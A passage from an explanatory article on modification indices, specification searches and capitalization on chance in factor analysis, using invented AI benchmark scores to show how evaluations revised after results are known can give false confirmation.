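# Modification indices, post-hoc respecification and AI evaluations revised after the results are known

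## What a test model claims and what would confirm it

Post-hoc respecification means changing a statistical model after seeing where it fits the data badly, then fitting the changed model to the same data. It is common in factor analysis and structural equation modelling, the methods psychologists use to work out what a questionnaire or an intelligence test measures. Analysts usually choose the change using the modification index, which estimates how much the model's misfit would fall if they removed one restriction. The changed model fits better, often much better, but this doesn't show that it is closer to the truth, because the analyst chose the change to improve the fit.

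People who evaluate AI systems do something similar. A team runs several systems through a test, looks at the scores, and then drops some questions, corrects the answer key or reports only part of the results. There are often good reasons for this, but the final score then depends partly on choices the team made after seeing the scores. Understanding why that matters requires knowing what a test model implies and what results would support it.

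Suppose a developer publishes twelve benchmarks for language models, covering mathematics, programming, law and science, and says that all twelve measure a single ability, reasoning. The developer has scores for 401 AI systems on every benchmark. The example and its numbers are invented, but researchers do make such claims. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, retained a single common dimension for twelve real benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single dimension for ten benchmarks.

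### The factor model

An item is one scored question or task. A benchmark holds many items, and a scoring rule turns a system's answers into a score, such as the percentage correct, so each system in the example has twelve scores. Reasoning ability is what Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls a construct, a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Analysts represent it statistically with a factor, an unobserved quantity they infer from several observed scores.

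For the first benchmark, the model is

y₁ = ν₁ + λ₁η + ε₁

Here y₁ is a system's score and η (eta) is its level on the factor. The loading λ₁ (lambda) is how much the expected score rises when the factor rises by one unit. The intercept ν₁ (nu) is the expected score of a system whose factor level is zero. The residual ε₁ (epsilon) is the part of the score that the factor does not explain, including the effects of knowledge specific to that benchmark, lucky guesses and mistakes in the answer key. UCLA's research computing office, OARC, teaches this model in its online seminar as a linear regression with an unobserved predictor.

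Stacking the twelve equations gives

y = ν + Λη + ε

where y, ν and ε are now columns of twelve numbers and Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor (in this case one column).

Nobody can check this equation one system at a time, because η never appears in the data. What analysts can check is its consequence for the way scores vary together. If the residuals have no correlation with the factor, the covariance matrix of the scores, which lists the variance of each score and the covariance of each pair, must equal

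Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ

Φ (phi) contains the variances and covariances of the factors, so with one factor it is a single number. Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Θ (theta) contains the variances and covariances of the residuals. The intercepts drop out because adding a constant to a score does not change its variance or covariances.

The zeros in Θ express most of the theory. The single-ability model puts a zero in every cell that pairs two different benchmarks, meaning that no two benchmarks have anything in common apart from ability. If all scores and the factor have variance one, the correlation between any two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the model leaves 0.14 unexplained, perhaps because both benchmarks took problems from the same mathematics competition. This leftover association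 is called a residual covariance. Jak and Jorgensen, in *Model Specification and Model Identification*, report a rule of thumb that a gap above 0.10 between observed and implied correlations is large.

### Degrees of freedom

A model can fail to fit the data only if it has fewer free parameters (values the software estimates from the data) than known values to match. Twelve scores have 12 variances and 66 covariances, which makes 78 known values, or p(p + 1)/2 for p scores. The one-factor model has 24 free parameters: 12 loadings and 12 residual variances. The analyst fixes the factor's variance at one because an unobserved quantity has no natural unit. The difference, 78 − 24 = 54, is the model's degrees of freedom. Including the average scores doesn't change this number, because it adds 12 known values and 12 free intercepts.

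The twelve residual variances can adjust to match any observed variances, so the model's fit depends on whether 12 loadings can reproduce 66 covariances. That leaves 54 independent ways for the model to fail to match the data. With only three benchmarks, the one-factor model has six free parameters for six known values, so it reproduces the data exactly and its fit tests nothing. Each parameter that an analyst frees in the larger model removes one of the 54 and brings the model closer to that untestable state.

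### How analysts measure fit

Estimation software looks for the parameter values that bring Σ as close as possible to S, the covariance matrix in the sample. The standard measure of the distance between them is the maximum likelihood discrepancy

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

which is zero when the two matrices match and grows as they diverge. (The bars stand for the determinant of a matrix, tr for the sum of its diagonal.) The chi-square statistic multiplies the smallest attainable F by the sample size:

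χ² = (N − 1)F

Some programs use N in place of N − 1. If the model is correct, the statistic will average 54, the degrees of freedom, and will exceed about 72 in only one sample out of twenty. Unlike in most significance tests, the researcher's own theory is the null hypothesis, so the researcher hopes not to reject it. If the developer gets a χ² of 162, the test rejects the single-ability model, because a value that high would almost never occur by chance if the model were correct.

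Many analysts would keep a model that fails the χ² test. The UCLA seminar repeats a common view that the test nearly always rejects with 400 or more cases. Hayduk (2014), in *Shame for disrespecting evidence*, answers that this is mathematically wrong, because χ² for a correct model stays near its degrees of freedom however large the sample. He argues that if χ² rises with N, something is wrong with the model. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a small but real misfit matters, which is still disputed. The popular fit indices are based on the view that it often doesn't.

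One of them, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), spreads the excess misfit over the degrees of freedom and the sample:

RMSEA = √[ max(χ² − df, 0) / (df × (N − 1)) ]

For the developer this is √[108 / (54 × 400)], or 0.071. The comparative fit index (CFI) instead sets the model against a deliberately bad baseline, in which, as David Kenny describes it in an online guide to fit, the scores vary but do not correlate:

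CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The subscript marks the baseline, and analysts replace a negative difference with zero. With twelve scores the baseline has 66 degrees of freedom. If its χ² is 3,066, the CFI is 1 − 108/3,000, or 0.964.

The best-known cutoffs come from a simulation by Hu and Bentler, who took a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 as signs of good fit. The UCLA seminar also gives a looser scale for the RMSEA that treats 0.05 to 0.08 as reasonable and 0.10 or more as poor. So the developer's model fails the chi-square test, passes on CFI, and passes or fails on RMSEA depending on the cutoff. A developer who did not name the index and cutoff in advance can choose them after seeing these results.

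The cutoffs are also less reliable than their popularity suggests. Hu and Bentler simulated three-factor models, not single-factor ones. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, fitted models to about six million simulated data sets to find the cutoffs that would wrongly reject a correct model 5% of the time. In one setting, with six indicators, 200 cases and loadings of 0.4, the CFI cutoff was 0.813. Raising the loadings to 0.8 raised it to 0.979. AI benchmarks tend to correlate strongly with one another, which implies high loadings, so the customary 0.95 may well be too lenient for them. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* (2026) also found that suitable cutoffs often differ from the conventional ones.

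### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Even a model that passes every test may be wrong, most obviously because a different model can fit exactly as well. The UCLA seminar fits two models to seven questionnaire items answered by 2,571 people. One has two correlated factors, and the other explains that correlation by a third factor that influences both. Both models give a χ² of 66.768 on 13 degrees of freedom. They represent different causal theories, and their fit gives no reason to choose one over the other.

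A rival model need not contain a common cause. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 data sets from a network in which fifteen intelligence subtests influence one another directly, with no general ability behind them. Models with a general factor fitted these data about as well as they fit real intelligence tests. The fit was imperfect, but the fit indices were within the range researchers usually accept. The chi-square test did detect the misfit, which supports Hayduk's position. On the network account, a general factor is still a useful summary, much as "general health" is, but it does not cause the scores. Benchmark results also have possible rival explanations. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor, so part of what looks like one ability may be the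 general improvement of AI systems over time.

A model can also fit well because its structure lets it fit many different datasets. Preacher (2006), in *Quantifying Parsimony in Structural Equation Modeling*, generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for three variables and fitted two models to all of them, each with five free parameters. The typical gap between observed and fitted correlations was 0.246 for one model and 0.082 for the other. Because the data were random, the second model's better fit came from its structure, and counting parameters would not have revealed this advantage.

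*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers intend, to AI benchmarks. Good fit is only slight evidence of construct validity. A single factor that the developer calls "reasoning ability" could reproduce all 66 covariances perfectly and still be familiarity with multiple-choice questions or exposure to leaked answers, since the equations would be the same.

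Evidence for the factor's name has to come from elsewhere. Scores should correlate with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity) and noticeably less with measures of something else (discriminant validity). In Kearns's example, if the mathematics benchmark MATH correlates no more with FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark, than with a test of geography or history trivia, there is little reason to speak of mathematical ability rather than general benchmark performance. This is a problem for the developer, because uniformly high correlations are what help a one-factor model fit. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only about half came with any justification that they measured what they should.

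### Exploratory and confirmatory work

In exploratory factor analysis the data determine how many factors there are and which scores load on them, whereas in confirmatory factor analysis the researcher states the pattern in advance and tests whether the correlations it implies match the data. Whether an analysis is confirmatory depends on whether the researcher stated the hypothesis before looking at the data, not on the software. Jak and Jorgensen count even a series of models as confirmatory, provided that the researchers wrote them all down beforehand. Once a researcher uses the misfit of one model to choose the next, the work becomes exploratory, and the resulting model is a hypothesis that needs to be tested on a new sample.

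In *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020) derived a network model from the intelligence scores of 1,800 Americans and then fitted it to those same scores. The CFI was 1 and the RMSEA 0.026. Because a model ought to fit the data it was derived from, they treated this result only as a check that they had specified the model correctly. They used the scores of 1,112 Hungarians for the confirmatory test.

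A result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the developer's suite had a 90% chance of passing its fit test if it measures one ability and a 10% chance if it does not. Someone who began undecided should be 90% confident after a pass. Now suppose the developer was always going to drop poorly fitting benchmarks or free more parameters until the model passed, so that the chances were 99% and 80%. A pass should then make that person only about 55% confident.

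A result-dependent revision is a change to the items, the scoring rule or the reported subset, made by people who know the results and might have chosen differently if the results had been different. It is the equivalent, for a test, of respecifying a statistical model. False confirmation means presenting a result as support for a claim when the revision made that result likely whether or not the claim is true. "False" describes the support, and the claim itself may still be correct. A team can avoid false confirmation by reporting the revision as exploratory and testing the revised version on fresh data.

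Neither term implies an intention to deceive. A team might recheck the answer key only where its own system scored worse than expected. Every error it corrects may be real, and it may record each correction openly. The system's score still comes out too high, because the team didn't look for errors that had raised it.

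## How a modification index is calculated and used to change a model

The developer's one-factor model fixes 66 residual covariances at zero, one for each pair of benchmarks, and the χ² of 162 means that the model is wrong somewhere. To find out where, the developer could free each covariance in turn, refit the model and see how far χ² falls, but that would take 66 more runs. The modification index estimates each of these falls using only the original run, and most software can print all 66 estimates.

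### The index as a score test

Estimation software chooses the parameter values that maximise the log-likelihood ℓ, which measures how probable the model makes the data. The χ² statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of a model that reproduces the sample covariances exactly and that of the fitted model.

Take one restricted parameter, ψ (psi), say the residual covariance between the third and seventh benchmarks. At the fitted solution the log-likelihood is flat in the direction of every free parameter, because otherwise the software would have kept moving. It need not be flat in the direction of ψ, which the analyst held at zero. The slope there is called the score:

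U = ∂ℓ/∂ψ, evaluated at ψ = 0

If U is zero, a small change in ψ would not raise the log-likelihood. If U is far from zero, the restriction is lowering the log-likelihood, and the sign of U gives the direction in which ψ would move if freed. Statisticians call a test based on this slope a score test or a Lagrange multiplier test. As Brown and Templin (2020) explain in *Modification indices for diagnostic classification models*, it needs only the restricted model, whereas a likelihood ratio test needs both the restricted and the freed model.

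The size of the gain also depends on how quickly the slope flattens out. If ψ moves by a small amount δ and the free parameters readjust to suit, the log-likelihood changes by approximately

Uδ − ½Iδ²

where I is the information the data hold about ψ after the other parameters are accounted for. With the subscript 1 for the free parameters and 2 for ψ,

I = I₂₂ − I₂₁I₁₁⁻¹I₁₂

I₂₂ is the curvature of the log-likelihood in the direction of ψ alone. The second term is subtracted because changing other parameters can have some of the same effect as changing ψ. For example, raising the loadings of both benchmarks also raises the covariance the model implies between them. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call I the partial information and use the same derivation for AI benchmark items.

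The change in log-likelihood is greatest where U − Iδ = 0, so at δ = U/I. This is the expected parameter change, the value ψ would be expected to take if freed:

EPC = U/I

Putting that value back into the expression gives a gain of U²/2I. Since χ² counts log-likelihood twice, the estimated fall in χ² is

MI = U²/I

and therefore MI = EPC² × I.

Brown and Templin credit Sörbom with describing these one-parameter score tests as modification indices in 1989. His version allowed for changes in all the other parameters, unlike the index in the earlier program LISREL V. According to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *Tests of Structural Equation Models*, the expected parameter change (EPC) came after the original index, as an additional statistic. In *Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?*, Saris, Satorra and van der Veld (2009) give the relationship between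 the two as MI = (EPC/σ)², where σ is the standard error of the EPC, and credit it to a 1987 article by Saris, Satorra and Sörbom. The two formulas agree because σ = 1/√I.

If the model is correct, the index follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. It then averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, so analysts usually use 3.84 as the threshold. The calculation is approximate, and according to the SAS Institute's documentation page *Modification Indices* (1999), fitting the alternative models often gives more accurate tests.

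### Reading a real table of indices

*Modification Index Examples* (Newsom, 2025) fits one factor to six self-esteem items answered by 118 people. The log-likelihood is −757.201 for this model and −747.474 for the unrestricted one. Twice the difference gives a χ² of 19.454 on 9 degrees of freedom. The model fails the χ² test (p = 0.022) and has an RMSEA of 0.099. Four of the 15 residual covariances have modification indices above 3.84. The last two columns here are calculated from Newsom's figures.

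| Items (in Newsom's order) | MI | EPC | Information, MI/EPC² | Estimated χ² if freed (8 df) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 12.9 | 0.154 | 545 | 6.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 11.2 | 0.191 | 308 | 8.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 9.5 | −0.138 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 3 and 5 | 6.6 | −0.181 | 203 | 12.8 |

The covariance of items 2 and 5 has the largest index, although the expected change is largest for items 1 and 3. The data contain more information about the first covariance, so a smaller change produces a larger index.

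The four indices add up to about 40, twice the total χ², so they cannot reflect four separate faults. A positive EPC means the model underpredicts the association between two items, and a negative EPC means the model overpredicts it. Here items 2 and 5 are more strongly associated than the model predicts, as are items 1 and 3, while the other two pairs, which each combine one item from each group, are less strongly associated than it predicts. All four indices could well reflect a single fault, perhaps a missing second factor.

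An analyst who looks only at fit has no reason to find that out. The 5% critical value on 8 degrees of freedom is 15.5, so freeing any one of the four covariances would probably make the failing model pass. Freeing the first would lower the RMSEA from 0.099 to zero. The four models make different claims about the questionnaire, and the analyst could report whichever is easiest to explain.

### A large index is not the same as a large error

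Each case adds information, so I and the index for a given expected change both grow in proportion to the sample size. Suppose a residual correlation has an EPC of 0.05 and, with 200 cases, a standard error of 0.05, which gives an index of 1. With 800 cases the standard error halves and the index is 4, just over the threshold. With 3,200 cases the index is 16, although the error in the model is the same size as it was with 200.

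The index also depends on other features of the model, such as the size of its loadings. Saris and colleagues fitted a one-factor model to exact population values from two factors correlated at 0.95, which most researchers would treat as one. With the sample size set at 400, the index for this harmless error became significant once the loadings exceeded 0.8. AI benchmarks tend to have high loadings, so their indices may often be significant for differences too small to matter.

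A small index also does not show that a restriction is right. In another of their examples, the true value of a restricted covariance is 0.2. An EPC of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.112 would give an index of only 0.8 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.32, which contains both zero and the true value.

Saris and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating the test's power, its chance of detecting an error big enough to matter. They suggest counting an error as that big if it reaches 0.1 for a residual correlation or 0.4 for a loading, but admit that these numbers are rather arbitrary. When the index is not significant, they accept the restriction if power is high and call the result inconclusive if power is low. When the index is significant and power is high, they look at the EPC and ignore the error if it is trivial.

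They conclude that there is a misspecification when the index is significant and power is low, because even an insensitive test has detected something. This is the weakest part of the scheme. For items 2 and 5 in Newsom's data, the power to detect a residual correlation of 0.1 is about 7%, while the chance of a false alarm is 5%, so a significant result is only slightly more likely with an error of that size than with none. The result could still indicate a much larger error, but an analyst who picked the index because it was the largest of 15 should be more cautious about concluding this.

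### A forward search

Most analysts who use modification indices free parameters one at a time, beginning with the restricted model. This is a forward search.

An analyst must decide which parameters are eligible to be freed. In *Can Specification Searches Be Useful for Hypothesis Generation?*, Green and Thompson (2010) call this set the search family and would admit only parameters that make sense in the study at hand. In a model of AI benchmark scores, for example, the family might include residual covariances only between benchmarks that draw on the same source of problems. An analyst who uses the software's full list has chosen the largest family available. For a model of hospital employees' attitudes with 21 measured variables and seven factors, Green and Thompson compared a family of 69 parameters with one of 178. Most of the difference was residual covariances, which they left out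 of the smaller family because researchers often free them to improve fit without any conceptual reason. In *Impact of Measurement Model Modification on Structural Parameter Integrity*, Fan (2010) mentions a study that added 77 residual covariances before turning to its main question.

The analyst then frees the parameter with the largest index, or chooses one that is easier to justify or has a larger EPC. Requiring a justification is sensible, but it restrains the search much less if the analyst supplies it after seeing the index, because almost any two benchmarks have something in common, such as a multiple-choice format, long questions or being written by the same laboratory. The requirement is a real restriction only if the analyst lists the acceptable reasons before computing the indices.

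After each change the analyst refits the model and gets a new set of indices. Brown and Templin advise against adding several parameters at once, because each index compares the current model with one that frees only that parameter. In Newsom's example, freeing one covariance might remove most of the case for freeing the other three. Green and Thompson used a quicker method that estimates, without refitting, how much each further parameter would add to those already selected. When they compared it with the refitting method on the covariance matrix of all 3,694 employees, both methods chose the same first four parameters, though in a different order. In the larger family, the parameter that came fifth by the quicker method came thirteenth with refitting, so the choice of algorithm can change the final model.

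The analyst decides when to stop the search. A common formal rule is to stop when the largest remaining index is no longer significant at the 5% level. An analyst can also stop as soon as a fit index reaches the desired value. In Green and Thompson's data, the RMSEA fell from 0.068 to 0.051 after four additions, 0.044 after eight and 0.041 after twelve. An analyst aiming for 0.06 could have stopped by the fourth addition, and one aiming for 0.05 by the eighth.

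In *Structural Equation Modeling in Practice*, Anderson and Gerbing (1988) thought that some respecification was unavoidable because initial measurement models "almost invariably" fit badly. But they too wanted the final model tested on another sample.

### Backward searches and dropping items

A backward search begins with every parameter in the search family free and removes those that contribute least. It uses the Wald test, which for a single parameter is

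W = (estimate / standard error)²

The Wald statistic, W, estimates how much χ² would rise if the analyst fixed a free parameter at zero. In a backward search, the analyst fixes the candidate with the smallest W at zero, refits the model and repeats until every remaining candidate is significant. As in a forward search, the analyst chooses the candidate parameters and the significance threshold.

Green and Thompson suggest that backward searches may make fewer mistakes, because the starting model leaves less out. But the developer can't run one over all 66 residual covariances, because the model has only 54 degrees of freedom and the data couldn't determine all the estimates. One alternative is a two-stage search, which adds parameters by their modification indices and then removes any that Wald tests show to be unnecessary. This gives a simpler model, but both stages use the same sample,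 so a covariance added because it was large by chance in that sample will often pass the Wald test too.

An analyst can also drop an item. If benchmarks 3 and 7 share a residual covariance, removing benchmark 7 eliminates the problem without adding a parameter, but it also removes that benchmark's 11 covariances with the others. The remaining eleven-benchmark model has 55 covariances and 11 loadings, which leaves 44 degrees of freedom. Dropping the benchmark therefore removes ten of the original 54 degrees of freedom, while freeing one covariance removes one. The difference in χ² between the two models is not a valid test, because they describe different data.

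In an AI evaluation, freeing a residual covariance changes how the developer explains the twelve published scores but not the scores themselves. If the developer reports an average, dropping a benchmark changes every system's result and possibly the ranking. Dropping one is sometimes right, for instance if benchmark 7 turns out to contain copies of benchmark 3's problems. But the association between two scores cannot show whether either benchmark is defective, or which one.

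### What a search finds when there is nothing to find

Suppose the one-factor model is exactly right. All 66 residual covariances are then zero in the population, but each still has a 5% chance of producing an index above 3.84, so on average 66 × 0.05 = 3.3 of them will. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one index above 3.84 would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or about 97%.

If the 66 indices were independent, the largest would typically be about 6.6. For all 66 to have an even chance of staying below a value x, each must stay below it with probability 0.5^(1/66), or 0.9896, and for a chi-square with one degree of freedom that value is about 6.6. The indices share 54 degrees of freedom, so they are not independent, and the typical maximum is a little smaller. The average of 3.3 false alarms does not depend on independence.

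About half of all searches through a correct model of this size would turn up a modification index of 6.6 or more. An analyst who looked up only that index would find a p-value of 0.01 and think it fairly strong evidence against the restriction. That p-value applies to a single parameter named in advance, whereas the analyst picked the largest of 66 indices. Corrections for multiple tests exist, but Brown and Templin note that users of modification indices rarely apply them.

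Checking the EPC offers limited protection, because the search selects large estimates, which are on average too large. With 200 cases, the standard error of a residual correlation might be 0.07. A modification index of 6.6 then corresponds to an EPC of 0.07 × √6.6, or 0.18, well above the 0.1 that Saris and colleagues treat as worth detecting.

Zheng and Bentler (2023), in *Improved LM Test for Robust Model Specification Searches in Covariance Structure Analysis*, point out that models with more degrees of freedom offer more candidate paths and so more chances to free one that does not exist. They add that the risk decreases in larger samples. That is true when the model omits real parameters, because their indices grow with the sample and the analyst will tend to free them sooner. But if nothing is missing, 5% of indices exceed 3.84 at any sample size, and a larger sample only makes the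 spurious covariances smaller.

### How three changes can rescue a model

Suppose now that the developer had scores for only 200 systems and obtained a χ² of 130 on 54 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is

√[(130 − 54) / (54 × 199)] = 0.084

which is above 0.08, the usual upper limit for a reasonable fit. The developer frees three residual covariances, choosing the largest index each time, and χ² falls by 32. The model now has a χ² of 98 on 51 degrees of freedom, and its RMSEA is

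√[(98 − 51) / (51 × 199)] = 0.068

The model still fails the χ² test, but a developer who relies on the RMSEA can now call the fit reasonable.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement is real, but it can be roughly compared with what chance would produce. Three parameters chosen in advance that fit only noise would reduce χ² by about 3, one for each. The RMSEA would then rise slightly, to 0.087, because the model would have fewer degrees of freedom. If the developer instead chose the three largest of 66 indices that reflect only noise, those indices would typically be about 6.6, 5.0 and 4.2, a total of nearly 16. A fall of 16 in χ² would bring the RMSEA to 0.079. Choosing the largest indices could therefore take this model across the cutoff even if none of the three covariances existed.

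The RMSEA's penalty for extra parameters is too weak for this use. Freeing one parameter lowers the RMSEA whenever χ² falls by more than χ²/df, which here is 130/54, or 2.4. When the model is correct, about eight of the 66 modification indices will exceed 2.4 by chance. The penalty is reasonable for a parameter chosen in advance, but an analyst who searches the whole list will nearly always find one with an index above 2.4.

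The p-value for the whole model has the same defect. There are 45,760 ways to choose three covariances from 66, and a forward search tends to find one of the best-fitting combinations. The software then compares the result with a chi-square distribution on 51 degrees of freedom, as it would if the developer had specified those three covariances before collecting any scores. It subtracts one degree of freedom for each parameter in the final model but none for those the developer considered and left out. The output for the final model doesn't show that a search took place, so readers can't adjust for it unless the developer reports it.

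### Sampling noise and misplaced repairs

Fan distinguishes errors due to sampling fluctuation, in which the analyst fits accidents of the sample, from errors due to misspecification, in which the analyst frees the wrong parameter because the model is wrong somewhere else. Misspecification can mislead the analyst even with data on the entire population.

Fan's simulation model shows how this happens. It has three factors with three main items each. Item 4 belongs mainly to the second factor, with a loading of 0.70, but also has a loading of 0.21 on the first. The two factors correlate at 0.6. If items 1 and 5 have loadings of 0.70 on the first and second factors respectively, the true correlations of item 4 are

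with item 1: 0.70 × (0.21 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.441

with item 5: 0.70 × (0.70 + 0.21 × 0.6) = 0.578

Suppose the analyst's model omits the smaller loading. Item 4 then needs a loading of 0.826 to reproduce its correlation of 0.578 with item 5. With that loading, the model implies a correlation of 0.70 × 0.826 × 0.6 = 0.347 between items 4 and 1, which leaves 0.094 unexplained. The same gap appears with items 2 and 3. Real estimation would spread the misfit across more of the model but couldn't remove it.

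None of these gaps comes from sampling, and the true model contains none of the residual covariances. An analyst who searches only among residual covariances may still free several of them, and the fit will improve each time. The analyst will then report that item 4 shares something specific with items 1, 2 and 3, when it is simply a partial measure of the first factor.

Including the right parameter among the parameters searched does not always solve the problem. In one example from Saris and colleagues, two outcomes each have their own measured cause, and an unmeasured influence affects both outcomes. Neither outcome affects the other. The analyst's model leaves out the shared influence, lets the first outcome affect the second, and estimates that effect at 0.2. Either of two changes would make this model fit the population data perfectly. Freeing the covariance between the two residuals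 gives the true model, while adding a direct path from the first outcome's cause to the second outcome leaves a false effect of about 0.24 between the outcomes. Because both models fit equally well, Saris and colleagues conclude that choosing between them requires substantive arguments.

The same ambiguity arises with AI benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues consider a trait that the model omits, such as a system's ability to keep to the required answer format. If four benchmarks depend on this trait, all six pairs among them can have residual covariances. A forward search might free these one by one, although a single additional factor would explain them all. According to Hardy and colleagues, a large index shows that a restriction does not fit the pattern of association, but not why.

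The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Large samples reduce sampling noise, and a fresh sample usually exposes a parameter that fitted only noise, because its estimate falls back towards zero. A misplaced repair can pass that test. If the model omits item 4's second loading, the same false covariances will tend to appear in every new sample, and the respecified model will fit each time. Green and Thompson observe that larger samples help indirectly, since avoiding noise in the early steps of a search leaves a better model for the later ones. The analyst still needs other evidence about the items themselves. For example, the developer could read the questions in benchmarks 3 and 7, remove any they have in common, and see whether the association disappears.

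## How often changes chosen from the data turn out to be wrong

If a search finds real faults in a model, it should find much the same faults in another sample from the same population. MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz tested this in *Model Modifications in Covariance Structure Analysis* (1992) by repeating searches on many samples from two large data sets. They were studying capitalization on chance, or choosing changes that fit chance features of one sample and so fail to hold in another.

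### The same search in different samples

One of the data sets was the survey of 3,694 hospital employees that Green and Thompson later used. MacCallum and colleagues searched the full data and noted the first four parameters the search added. They then drew ten samples at each of eight sizes and recorded the first four parameters added in each. The middle column below shows how often all four matched those for the full data. Green and Thompson recounted the matches by scoring each parameter separately, which gives 40 possible matches at each size. The last column shows their results. By their count, the match rate rose from 30% with 100 employees to 82% with 1,200.

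| Employees in each sample | Samples where all four changes matched (out of 10) | Individual changes that matched (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12 |
| 150 | 0 | 15 |
| 200 | 0 | 16 |
| 250 | 0 | 22 |
| 325 | 1 | 24 |
| 400 | 2 | 26 |
| 800 | 4 | 27 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 33 |

None of the 40 samples with 250 employees or fewer led to the same four changes as the full data. An analyst could not have seen this from the significance tests, because every added parameter was significant at the 1% level. The figures for larger samples are rough, since each is based on only ten searches. Six matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

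Green and Thompson therefore ran a larger study. They didn't have the employees' individual answers, so they generated artificial samples from the covariance matrix, 1,000 for each sample size. They ran every search twice, once with each of the lists of 69 and 178 eligible parameters described earlier. The longer list is close in size to the one MacCallum and colleagues used.

| Employees in each sample | All four matched (69 eligible) | Individual matches (69 eligible) | All four matched (178 eligible) | Individual matches (178 eligible) |
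|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17% | 65% | 6% | 52% |
| 500 | 46% | 82% | 21% | 70% |
| 800 | 67% | 90% | 32% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 78% | 94% | 39% | 81% |

Counting changes one at a time describes nearly the same facts as counting whole searches, though it makes the searches look much better. If each change has a 94% chance of matching and the chances are independent, all four will match 0.94⁴ of the time, or 78%, which is the figure in the table. For 200 employees and 69 eligible parameters, the same calculation gives 18%, compared with the 17% observed.

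So the disagreement is about what a search is for. A researcher who presents one final model as confirmed needs every change in it to be right, and Green and Thompson agree that searches are not reliable enough for that unless the sample is very large and few parameters are eligible. A researcher looking for ideas to test in a later study can tolerate some bad ones, and can also search further than four steps. In samples of 500 employees, the first eight changes included on average 94% of the first four found in the full data when 69 parameters were eligible, and 90% when 178 were. However, at least half of the longer list consists of other parameters.

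Green and Thompson conclude that searches can be useful for generating hypotheses with samples of about 500 or more. In a 1995 passage they quote, MacCallum called that use legitimate if researchers admit that they are exploring and test the result on new data, but he thought such responsible use was "the exception rather than the rule".

This study may make searches look better than they are elsewhere, partly because the hospital model had large faults to find. Freeing four parameters lowered its χ² from 3,215 to 1,825 in the full data, equivalent to a fall of about 75 in a sample of 200, or 19 for each change. Those are large modification indices, yet searches in samples of 200 employees rarely found all four changes. Searches would probably do worse on a model with smaller faults.

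Second, a match means only that the sample and the full data led to the same choice. The full-data search could also have freed the wrong parameters, for the reasons given in the previous section. To test whether a search finds the true model, researchers need data generated from a model they already know.

### Searches where the right answer is known

*Evaluating Local Model Misspecification with Modification Indices in Bayesian Structural Equation Modeling* (Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen, 2025) summarises a study MacCallum ran in 1986. He generated data from a true model, fitted several incorrect models to them, and repeatedly freed the parameter with the largest modification index as long as it was significant at the 1% level. With 100 cases, no search found the true model. With 300 cases, searches succeeded less often when the initial model contained more errors, and more often when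 he restricted which parameters they could free. Silvia and MacCallum (1988) and Kaplan (1988) obtained similar results.

Chou and Bentler got more encouraging results in 1990, though their searches sometimes freed irrelevant parameters even with moderate to large samples. Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen think the results may differ because some initial models had more severe errors than others. Hutchinson's 1993 study supports this explanation. She used population data, which have no sampling error, and modification indices still became less reliable as the initial model got worse.

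Analysts are most likely to want modification indices when a model fits badly, but the indices work best when the model is nearly right.

### What researchers did in practice

In *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology*, Breckler (1990) examined 72 articles published in four personality and social psychology journals between 1977 and 1987. In 28 of them, the researchers reported modifying their initial model. By his reading, they relied strictly on the data in 23 of the 28, used both data and theory in four, and gave only explicit theoretical grounds in one. They mentioned the problems with specification searches in three and tested the modified model on other data in two.

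The median sample in the 72 articles was 198 people. At about that size, none of MacCallum and colleagues' ten searches found the same four changes as a search of the full data, and only 6% to 17% of Green and Thompson's did. These rates may not apply to other models, but they give little reason to trust a model modified using a sample that small without a further test.

The most extreme case Breckler describes is a 1986 study of sexual and dating behaviour by Newcomb, Huba and Bentler. Their initial model had 80 free parameters and failed the χ² test. They added 37 correlations among the measurement errors (standardised residual covariances), and the model passed. The article did not report which errors they allowed to correlate, so readers could not tell what the final model specified. Breckler thought it unlikely that the pattern had any substantive meaning.

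The count of 28 is a minimum, because Breckler could only count changes that researchers disclosed. He points out that some may have presented the last model they tried as their first. His audit is also nearly forty years old, and the percentages describe psychology when the software was new.

### What an added covariance does to the other estimates

Adding residual covariances can change a model's main results, although researchers sometimes treat them as minor adjustments. Suppose, for example, that benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.70, C and D at 0.36, and the other four pairs at 0.42. A one-factor model cannot reproduce all six correlations. Its maximum likelihood loadings are about 0.83 for A and B and 0.52 for C and D.

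If the analyst frees the residual covariance of A and B, the model fits perfectly. The loadings of A and B fall to 0.70, those of C and D rise to 0.60, and the new residual covariance is 0.21:

A with B: 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.21 = 0.70

A with C: 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

C with D: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

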